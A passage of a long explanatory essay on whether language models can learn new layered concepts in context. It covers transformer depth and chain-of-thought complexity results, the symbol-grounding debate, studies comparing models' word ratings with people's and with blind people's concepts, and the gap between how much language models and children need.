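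A typical sentence in a linear algebra textbook relates one unfamiliar concept, such as a row operation, to another, such as an elementary matrix. As a student studies the book over several weeks, her synapses change, so sentences that meant nothing to her begin to make sense. The model's weights don't change, so in each forward pass it reads the textbook, and any notes it has written, "with fresh eyes". Byrnes adds that the student's own notes would be little help to her earlier self, who would still need weeks to learn the material.

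The argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Mastering a new field means building new concepts on other new concepts, many levels up.
2. A released model's weights don't change, so everything new to it must come from the text in its window.
3. In every forward pass, the model has to get the meaning of that text using weights that contain none of the new concepts.
4. Nobody can understand some concepts before others, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to take such steps.
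5. Anything the model writes for itself is just more text, which it has to understand in the same way.
6. So beyond some height, the model can't use the tower, let alone add to it.

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He also leaves aside how much of current models' ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. The argument doesn't cover systems that continue to update their weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes one way to do this, by training a model to do without a demonstration what it can already do with one in its prompt. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but he treats this as a separate question and says that time will tell.

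His evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work say that models fall back on familiar concepts, and he thinks models do worst on private software unlike anything on the internet. These observations concern the models of early 2026 and may have other explanations. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has.

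One reader worried that the same reasoning, applied ten years earlier, would have ruled out a transformer doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work, which involves learning how unfamiliar code fits together. Byrnes answered that the work needn't involve any learning. Language models have seen at least two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years to read day and night, and someone who had read that much could do the job by recombining what they knew. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to test, because any success can count as recombination until someone shows that the concepts were new to the model.

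### What one pass can compute

Mathematicians can study the premise about layers precisely by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it.

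Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and stacks these circuits. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the total depth. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for transformers whose precision stays constant as the input grows: they can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve without MAJORITY gates.

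One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would carry out the instructions one at a time. Theorists widely believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

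Even if the theorists are right, the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A network can combine the instructions for the cups in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one instruction remains. For 2,048 instructions, this takes 11 rounds. If each round took eight layers, the network would need 88 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. So the theorem doesn't rule out a network of GPT-3's size solving any such list that fits in its window. It also doesn't show that 96 layers are too few for linear algebra, and nobody knows how many layers that would take.

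Learning is harder to speed up in this way, because each change to the weights depends on the one before. Another reader of Byrnes's post argued that a single pass can imitate only about one step of gradient descent per layer, however long the network's context window is. GPT-3's training took roughly 94,000 steps, nearly 1,000 for each of its layers. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of gradient descent.

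An example with invented figures shows how the limit would affect concepts that build on one another. Suppose GPT-3 needs 30 of its 96 layers to recover the meaning of "matrix multiplication" from a textbook in its prompt, which leaves 66 for everything that depends on it. If "eigenvector", which builds on matrix multiplication, takes another 30, and a third concept that builds on eigenvectors takes 30 more, only six layers remain, too few for a fourth concept that also needs 30.

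The network doesn't start entirely afresh in every pass, because the software keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens. The network therefore doesn't have to work out what "matrix multiplication" means each time it produces a new token. But attention in layer 31 is the first that can read what layer 30 produced. Information can move from an earlier token to a later one, but never from a later layer to an earlier one. The number of layers therefore limits how many concepts the network can build on one another in one pass, and a longer explanation doesn't add any layers. The network can still use the same 30 layers to work out many unrelated concepts at different tokens.

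### What written steps add

A model can send information from its last layer back to its first by writing it out as text, because later passes use that text as input. If GPT-3 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of layers it can compute in sequence grows from 96 to about 96,000.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before answering. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. They proved that

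TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t(n) tokens. The right side means that a Turing machine can do whatever the transformer does using memory proportional to t(n) + log n. It would need about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

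The proof of the left side builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token per step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the past moves to work out the machine's current position, then finds the last token from when the machine was there and retrieves the symbol written at that spot, so the transformer never has to store the whole tape in one place. The non-linear step of a layer then looks up the machine's next action.

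The number of tokens makes a large difference, as the results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and in Merrill and Sabharwal's paper show:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a Turing machine can solve in about n steps, including the cups |
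| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of the result in the last row for softmax attention, the form that GPT-3 and other practical models use.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a transformer could solve m linear equations in m unknowns, using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number as hours do on a clock. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain a slightly larger class called NC¹. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answer directly for every m, even if its width grows as a power of m.

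If the model writes out its steps, however, four layers with five attention heads each are enough to solve any number of equations. The model uses Gaussian elimination, the method students learn. At each step it removes one unknown from all the equations but one and writes out the new set. Each pass through the network does only a small part of a step, so running more passes makes up for the fixed number of layers.

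### Whether training would find it

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal themselves point out. If no transformer can solve a problem, training won't help, but proving that some transformer can solve it doesn't mean that one will learn to. Byrnes made a similar point about recurrent networks in 2020. They can in principle imitate any algorithm, but he guessed that a recurrent network imitating the search in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero might be a million times less efficient than the original.

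Experiments show that training can succeed when the data include the steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two other tasks. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60 per cent, while those trained on worked solutions learned to solve the problems, even for inputs longer than any in their training. Li and colleagues found much the same for three tasks that theorists think are inherently sequential, including rearrangements like those of the cups. Transformers that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed.

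But the models in these experiments learned the procedure in training, as Feng and colleagues' transformers did with Gaussian elimination. In Byrnes's test, the model would have to learn elimination from the textbook in its prompt and then go beyond it. He grants that a language model could "emulate a Turing Machine without understanding what the Turing Machine is doing", and that in this trivial sense it can do anything, but he doesn't think a real model would ever learn a subject that way.

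His main critic in the 2026 discussion suggested a more realistic approach. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, so that later passes could pick up the concept quickly. In the example above, if the explanation reduced the number of layers needed for "matrix multiplication" from 30 to five, 91 layers would remain instead of 66. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write such explanations, try several versions, and detect when one wasn't working. The critic admitted that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it.

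Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain explanations like this, and that the model's notes only make the textbook longer. He believes that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra, and that 10,000 passes of written reasoning are no better than one.

This claim covers every possible text, so a single counterexample would refute it. Feng and colleagues' result also weakens it a little. A four-layer network can solve a large set of equations even though no single pass comes close to handling the whole set. Perhaps a model could also develop a new concept without handling the whole subject at once. But the network solves the equations by elimination, a fixed procedure that someone else invented, and there is no known procedure for inventing concepts.

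The critic's proposal also becomes harder to carry out as concepts build on one another. Suppose each new concept's definition mentions two concepts from the level below. To explain a concept ten levels up entirely in familiar words, the model would have to spell out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, pieces at the bottom. It can avoid this by defining each concept once and referring back to it, but then a single pass has to follow the references up ten levels, which uses up layers. A model could instead work through the levels in writing, but it would use more tokens each time it needed the concept. People avoid this repeated work by chunking, as the chess master did.

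Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's activations from the previous token, so the model didn't have to put everything into words. A related design, the looped transformer, runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that it can carry out any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, with the same number of rounds.

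The participant imagined an optimist and a sceptic arguing over such a design. The sceptic says that the first layer's weights would still not represent the new concepts. The optimist replies that they wouldn't need to, because the weights would contain a way of learning and the activations would contain what the model had learned. This design is close to Shah's recurrent network from 2021. Byrnes accepts that a network carrying a billion numbers forward could in principle imitate another learner's billion weights. He strongly believes that training would never produce such a network in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude too much compute. He bases this on his judgement of how training works, and the theorems neither support nor contradict it.

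### How much a prompt can hold

The model is limited by how much information a prompt can contain, as well as by its number of layers. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. The model chooses each token using a list of 12,288 numbers, which takes up nearly 200,000 bits at two bytes per number. So one written token can pass on only a tiny part of what the last layer computed.

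A full window of 2,048 tokens holds at most about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. The weights take up 350 gigabytes, nearly 90 million times as much. Ordinary English contains less information than this maximum because much of it is predictable. People guessing text achieve 0.7 bits per character, and at that rate 1,500 words contain less than 1 kilobyte.

When GPT-3 reads a full window of text, which holds 4 kilobytes, the keys and values it computes take up almost 10 gigabytes. But it computes all of them from that text and its fixed weights, so the same text always produces the same numbers, apart from rounding. The activations therefore can't contain more than 4 kilobytes of information about anything the model didn't learn in training.

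The context window limits how much new material GPT-3 can take into account at once. Byrnes's bicycle mechanic knows thousands of connected facts, and at ten tokens each, only about 200 would fit. Software could keep the rest in files and swap them in when needed, so the total has no limit. But the model could never check a new idea against all the facts in a single pass, and something would have to select the relevant ones each time.

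The limit does not determine how much a model could do with those 4 kilobytes. The basic axioms of arithmetic fit on a single page, and mathematicians are still discovering what follows from them. A new concept can also take few bits to specify if the learner already has the parts, as with the banana hat. At 15.6 bits per token, a window of a million tokens holds about 2 megabytes, enough for a linear algebra textbook and notes. For recent models, Byrnes's prediction therefore depends much more on the number of layers than on the size of the window.

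## What can be learned from text alone

A linear algebra textbook explains new terms in words the reader should already know, but GPT-3 had to learn even those words from other words. It was trained on many sentences about apples, chairs and colours, without any experience of the things themselves. Long before GPT-3, people asked whether anyone could learn what words mean this way. Philosophers and linguists still disagree, partly because they use "meaning" in different senses. Psychologists have meanwhile begun to measure which parts of human knowledge a model picks up from text and which it misses.

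### Symbols explained by symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each symbol the learner looks up is defined only by more symbols to look up. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language, though people have deciphered ancient scripts in much the same way, using their own language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, who would have nothing outside the dictionary to connect the symbols to.

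The example builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself following rules for handling Chinese symbols by their shape to produce replies that a Chinese speaker would take for a native speaker's. He argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Harnad concludes that the symbols in such a system have meaning only for the people who interpret them, as the words in a book do. He thinks real meaning requires the system to have its own connection between symbols and things.

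He thought the senses could supply this connection. An animal that sees two horses forms an internal copy of each, which lets it tell them apart. To recognise either as a horse, it also needs a detector for the features that horses share and mules lack. A name can then attach to whatever the detector picks out, and names can combine into descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a single sentence.

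In this scheme, only the lowest level of concepts needs the senses, and learners can build the rest from words. The grounding problem therefore applies to the bottom of Byrnes's tower of concepts, and his argument about layers to the top.

Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and suggested that they could learn the feature detectors that connect symbols to the things they name. To learn to detect horses, though, a network needs sensory input from horses. GPT-3 is a neural network, so it is the right kind of machine for Harnad's solution, but its only input is text, which, like a dictionary, relates words only to other words.

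The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in 2020. They define form as the observable marks of language, and meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents people use them to express. For example, a guest who says "It's cold in here" may want someone to close the window, though the sentence doesn't mention a window. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out their argument that language models can't grasp meaning because they train on form alone, and meaning can't be learned from form alone.

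Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to two people talking. It becomes very good at predicting what each will say, and might take the place of one of them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain that its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help if it had to decide which object was a coconut. It knows which words tend to appear near "coconut", but it knows those words only through other words.

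Bender and Koller's hypothetical octopus, which learns language only from text messages, probably couldn't pick out a coconut, but it might still know that coconuts grow on palms, hold liquid and hurt when they fall on people. Whether this counts as knowing what "coconut" means depends on how meaning is defined, and Bender and Koller's definition excludes it.

### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also imagined learning a programming language from source code alone, without seeing what any program does. They considered the objection that programmers write tests into their code, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that are true, so a learner who read enough of them might work out what the code does.

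*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this objection. Its learner gets far better information than text provides. It can choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and it is always told correctly whether the two have the same value there. After a finite number of these queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then use these representations to decide whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. In the proof, understanding a language only requires passing this test.

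Let ⟦e | κ⟧ stand for the value of expression e in context κ. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if

⟦e | κ⟧ is the same for every κ in which e makes sense

Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, because 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. Here the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings, shortest first, and asking whether each equals 2+6. It stops at the first yes, which is "8". If it does the same for 3+5, it also stops at "8", so the two expressions must be equal. The search always ends, because the learner will eventually reach the original expression, which equals itself. Assertions are therefore enough for any strongly transparent language, though the learner never finds out that eight is how many legs an octopus has. (Merrill and colleagues' test doesn't ask for that.)

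Variables make a language less transparent because the same expression can have different values. For example, x + 6 equals 8 after x = 2 and 9 after x = 3. Merrill and colleagues use this dependence on context to construct a family of languages that no learner can master. Each language has a secret number M, which may be infinite, and each program checks whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries 1, 10 and 1,000, and finds each time that the check has the same value as "true". M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The check for 2,000, which the learner hasn't tried, would be true in the first case and false in the second. However many checks come out true, some finite M will fit them all and give a different result from an infinite M for a larger number.

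This standard is severe, because a single mistake at any n counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million. It's also doubtful that the result has much to do with grounding. Someone who ran the programs for 1, 10 and 1,000 would see "True" three times and know no more about 2,000 than the learner does. The proof works because the learner's evidence is finite, as people's is.

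Merrill and colleagues give an English version, in which a text mentions an unspecified number and then describes n as less than that number. They suspect natural language is harder than code, since what a word like "that" refers to can depend on things outside the text, but they state that they have proved nothing about natural languages. Their theorem rules out a perfect learner for certain artificial languages and shows little about how well an imperfect one could do with English.

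### Relations and histories

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that a word's meaning comes from the thing it refers to. "Justice" refers to no object anyone could point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even a concrete term like "postage stamp" is a problem for this idea. If a country made its stamps from clear glass, or sold them entirely online, people would still recognise them as stamps. They could do this without having seen such examples because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

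On this account, a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts in someone's head. Most people who use the equation f = ma have only a vague idea of what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how force, mass and acceleration depend on each other. Similarly, in Carey's example of the count list, two-year-olds can put the number words in order before they know what the words are for.

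Piantadosi and Hill think text carries information about these relations because people used the relations to write it. Similarly, physicists were able to work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Piantadosi and Hill also cite research that matched words between two languages using only the relations among words within each. So something like the difficult version of Harnad's dictionary task is possible even for a system that has never had a first language, although the matching did not connect the words of either language to the world.

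Piantadosi and Hill call reference one optional part of a concept's role. They agree that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from text, lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. People lacked part of the concept of water before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, but the word "water" already had meaning. Piantadosi and Hill therefore think a model's concepts can become richer by degrees, as a person's do.

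Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, using two examples. In the first, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The tracks don't refer to anyone. In the second, a friend called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message, having just read it and knowing nothing else about Peano. Luke is wrong, because it was Gödel who proved this. But his mistake is about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of someone else.

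Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain this by the history of the word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. Speakers can also rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by "elm" because other people can tell them apart. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words might refer to things in the world even though the model has had no contact with them.

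Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a language model's words have meaning. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community of speakers, which might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Ants clearly have no such intention and Luke clearly does, but language models are a hard case. Mandelkern and Linzen also point out that their question differs from Bender and Koller's, which was whether a model can learn the relation between words and meanings.

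Reference in this sense requires very little knowledge. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus's word "coconut" may well refer to coconuts, even though the octopus can't pick one out.

The three sides disagree less than they seem to, because they use "meaning" in different senses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has regardless of who uses it, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller define meaning by speakers' intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss what words refer to and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Piantadosi and Hill focus on how concepts are organised in the mind. GPT-3's words could refer to coconuts, and its concept of a coconut could be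 structured much like a person's, even if GPT-3 intended nothing and couldn't recognise a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill's sense is the most useful for comparing learners, because researchers can test how closely a model's concepts match people's.

### Colours and directions

Colour suits such tests well because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. CIELAB, a standard colour space, places each colour in three dimensions, with similar-looking colours close together. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this space with how language models represent colour words. One of the models was BERT, an earlier transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words in text.

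Abdou and colleagues started with 330 colour chips that 51 American English speakers had named, which gave each colour word a position in the colour space CIELAB. The network represents the same word as a list of 1,024 numbers, or a position in a 1,024-dimensional space. The researchers then checked whether words that are close together in one space are also close together in the other. The match was far from perfect, but Piantadosi and Hill cite the study as evidence that a network can recover important parts of the geometry of colour from text.

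Models did worse on the colours of particular objects. *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, an article by the translation company RWS, contrasts Abdou and colleagues' result with another 2021 result, by Paik and colleagues, which suggested that text-trained models don't represent the colours objects really have. The two findings are compatible, because people write phrases like "reddish orange" and "bluer than the sea", which relate colours to each other, but rarely write that a banana is yellow. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) reports that the match with perception also weakens when people describe colours in abstract or subjective terms, although the models could still compare colours.

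Harnad distinguishes judging how similar two things are from identifying what each one is. Abdou and colleagues tested something closer to judging similarity. A network could represent orange as lying between red and yellow and still be unable to pick out a red chip.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) investigated how much help a model needs to orient itself in a simple grid world drawn in text. They gave the model a few examples showing what a word such as "left" meant in the grid, then tested it on related words, such as "right", in a similar grid. They also tested colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, generalised from the examples to several concepts they hadn't covered.

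Directions show why a few examples might be enough once text has supplied the relations between words. Suppose a reader has learned from text that left is opposite right, that up is opposite down, and that the two pairs are at right angles. The four words can be matched to the sides of a square in eight ways that fit this description, because a square has four rotations and four mirror images. If someone points to one side and says "left", only two ways remain. "Right" must be the opposite side, but "up" and "down" could still be swapped until the reader sees an example of either one.

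Patel and Pavlick suggest that developers could therefore ground large text-trained models with little data. But the grid in the experiment was itself text, and GPT-3 had presumably read many tables and diagrams made of characters. Directions are also an easy case, with only four words and a very regular structure. Recognizing a horse is harder, because two examples wouldn't teach anyone to rule out every mule, which is why Harnad thought recognition needed learned feature detectors.

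### Rating thousands of words

Colours and directions are a tiny part of a vocabulary. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered about 4,442 words, from "flower" to "habit". It used two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. These people rated words on 18 scales, including how exciting the thing is, how much they experience it by smelling, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions as the people had received, and ran each model four times.

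Of the 18 scales, six concern the senses, five concern movement, and seven don't directly concern the senses or the body. On most of those seven, the models' average ratings had a rank correlation of more than 0.5 with people's. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations were significantly weaker on the 11 sensory and movement scales.

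Since people also disagree with each other, Xu and colleagues compared individual people with each other and with each run of a model. They then counted the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
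| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained on images also agreed with people better on scales related to vision. This fits the idea that pictures supply what text leaves out, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training images, and Gemini matched people on none of the six senses even though it was trained on images too. All four models are now old, so the table is better evidence about kinds of knowledge than about what current systems can do.

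Comparing concepts on one scale at a time can miss how similar they are overall. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count as well. Xu and colleagues therefore also used all the scales of each kind together to calculate the distances between words, and compared the models' distances with people's. For the two OpenAI models, the similarity to people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the senses than on the seven other scales, but about 0.2 lower on movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both the senses and movement.

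Minghua Wu, a member of Xu's team, and three other researchers then tested whether a model could make up the difference by training on human ratings (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can take images as well as text. Before fine-tuning, its ratings of how visual things are had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08). So the ability to process images hadn't given it a good sense of what people experience by sight, or at least not of how to express it as a rating.

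Fine-tuning the model on ratings of 2,358 English words raised the similarity between its layout of words and people's from 0.192 to 0.724 on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577, and training on English ratings raised the Dutch score from 0.125 to 0.641. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, training on them also raised the similarity score for movement from 0.105 to 0.345.

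The correlation for taste improved less, from 0.36 to 0.56 after training in English. Wu and colleagues think this is because people rate most words as having almost no taste, which gives the model little to learn from.

The model may have gained so much from a few thousand words because it already had most of the knowledge and needed only to learn how people use the scale, or because the ratings taught it about the senses. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on a question-answering task instead, it did no better than the original on five of 11 scales. If the training had mainly taught the model about smells and sounds, more of the gain should have carried over between tasks. So learning the scale probably accounts for a good part of the gain. But the model still had to extend the ratings to new words, which it could do only because it already represented some words as similar to others.

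The format of the task also affected the results in another recent study. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, often mentioning feelings, bodily states and social situations. The 21 models tested listed properties that differed from people's by a large and consistent margin, but the gap was much smaller when the models rated properties instead. The study also found features related to these kinds of experience inside Google's Gemma models. A model can therefore contain information about experience that it uses when rating properties but leaves out when listing them.

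### What people born blind know about colour

Language models can be compared with people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour must all come from language or from reasoning about what others tell them. They can learn the size and shape of a banana by touch, but not that it is yellow.

Blind people know a lot about what visual words mean. Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist, and her colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar various words are in meaning, including visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes the two groups' judgements as virtually indistinguishable. Blind children also use "look", "see" and colour words appropriately. Blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to "freedom", which nobody can perceive, and differently again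 to "rain", which they can hear and feel. This suggests that they don't simply treat visual words as abstract ones.

Language even passes on some associations that seem to depend on sight. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age do too, but to a lesser extent. So language seems to transmit part of the association, and vision seems to add the rest.

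Blind and sighted people's knowledge of appearance differs in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Bedny's group in which blind and sighted people compared animals by appearance. Both groups said that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. People often mention how big elephants are but seldom have a reason to compare a bear with a cow.

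In another study it describes, all but a few blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But blind participants didn't use colour when the researchers asked them to sort fruits and vegetables into groups. They knew that strawberries are red, but apparently didn't treat this as a reason to group them with tomatoes.

*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found a similar pattern when blind and sighted people mimed objects and listed their features. The groups shared much of their knowledge but differed in fine details, most of all for animals. Few people get to handle an animal like a bear, but for things people can handle, blind participants gestured about as often as sighted ones. To mime a banana, people in both groups might begin by peeling it, but sighted people were more likely to go on and trace its shape.

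This evidence favours Piantadosi and Hill over the strongest version of the octopus argument. Blind people's judgements of visual words are close to sighted people's, so people can learn something about colour from words. But blind people, unlike the octopus, learned language from people in the same room who were talking about things they could both touch or hear, and they can ask questions. A blind person who hears that two colours clash can relate this to sounds that clash. GPT-3 had no senses to draw on, and the studies of blind people can't show how much someone with no senses at all could learn from language.

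### Where text falls short

The difficulties in these studies have at least three causes, which call for different remedies. One is that people leave many things out of what they write. Text rarely compares bears with cows, and hardly anyone records how much they use their torso to experience a flower. People can write such things down, as they did for the fine-tuning data in Wu and colleagues' study. Photographs can supply many of the same facts without anyone having to think of them. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting more data, though nobody can list everything that people leave unsaid.

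Writers constantly mention other things that words can't convey, such as the colour red. A reader can learn from text that red is close to orange, signals danger and is the colour of blood, but a reader who has never seen a colour can't use any of this to pick out a red chip. More text wouldn't help, but a few labelled examples might, as Patel and Pavlick found with directions. Models that take images get many such examples, and researchers have also trained models on video filmed from a child's point of view. Smell, taste and the feeling of effort are harder to supply. It is also disputed whether a system that reliably picks out red chips would know what red looks like, or only which chips people call red.

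Some knowledge also requires the learner to act. A swimming manual can describe every stroke correctly, but readers still have to get into the water to find out what their own arms do and correct it. Sutton's complaint about pretraining concerns this kind of knowledge. Piantadosi and Hill likewise say that even models trained on images cannot simulate how their own behaviour, including what they say, affects their surroundings.

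Ratings of words can't measure physical skill. A model could agree perfectly with people about how much swimming involves the arms and be no closer to being able to swim. The low scores for movement in Xu and colleagues' study may therefore have more to do with what people leave out of their writing than with the model's lack of a body. Wu and colleagues' results support this reading, since the movement ratings improved without the model moving anything.

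Models can now learn by acting in some areas. When developers reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, they run its code and use the results to update its weights. Bender and Koller's learner, which could only read source code, is therefore no longer an accurate description of how the leading models learn programming, though it is a much better description of how they learn about swimming, which they cannot practise.

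These limits affect some concepts more than others. Nobody has seen or touched an eigenvector, and mathematicians have written down most of what they know about how eigenvectors relate to other concepts. The same is largely true of fractions once a child understands whole numbers. If Byrnes's model fails to extend linear algebra from a textbook, a lack of sensory experience probably isn't the main cause. It could still contribute, because students often picture vectors as arrows, and in the experiments that *The Grounding Gap* repeated, people drew on experience even for abstract ideas.

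## Models trained on as much language as a child hears

GPT-3 never saw or touched anything, but it had far more language to learn from than any child. Models need more language than children do, a difference researchers call the data gap. To find its causes, they train small networks on roughly as much language as a child hears, and sometimes on the words of one household.

### The size of the gap

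Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Once Upon a Time* that a child has met between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. They extrapolated from work by Gilkerson and colleagues, which gives a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, a child would meet only 26 to 91 million words in 13 years. The psychologist Michael Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that young children hear 1,537 words an hour. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 88 million by age 13. The low end of the 100 million to 1 billion estimate therefore has better support than the high end, unless older children get much more language from reading and other sources.

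GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. A token of ordinary English is about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 225 billion words, between 225 and 2,250 times as many as the 13-year-old has encountered. At Frank's rate, a child would need about 33,000 years to hear that many. The conversion from tokens to words is rough because it depends on the text and on how the software splits it. For example, Frank's collection of 24 million words of family conversation came to about 47 million tokens.

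The gap has grown since 2020. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that modern models train on around 10 trillion words, 10,000 to 100,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, so the estimate is realistic.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in one respect, because GPT-3 learned much besides English that no 13-year-old knows. A fairer comparison is how much language each learner needs to reach the same level of a given skill. Most of the research has tested grammar, which children master early.

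### Ten million words or a hundred million

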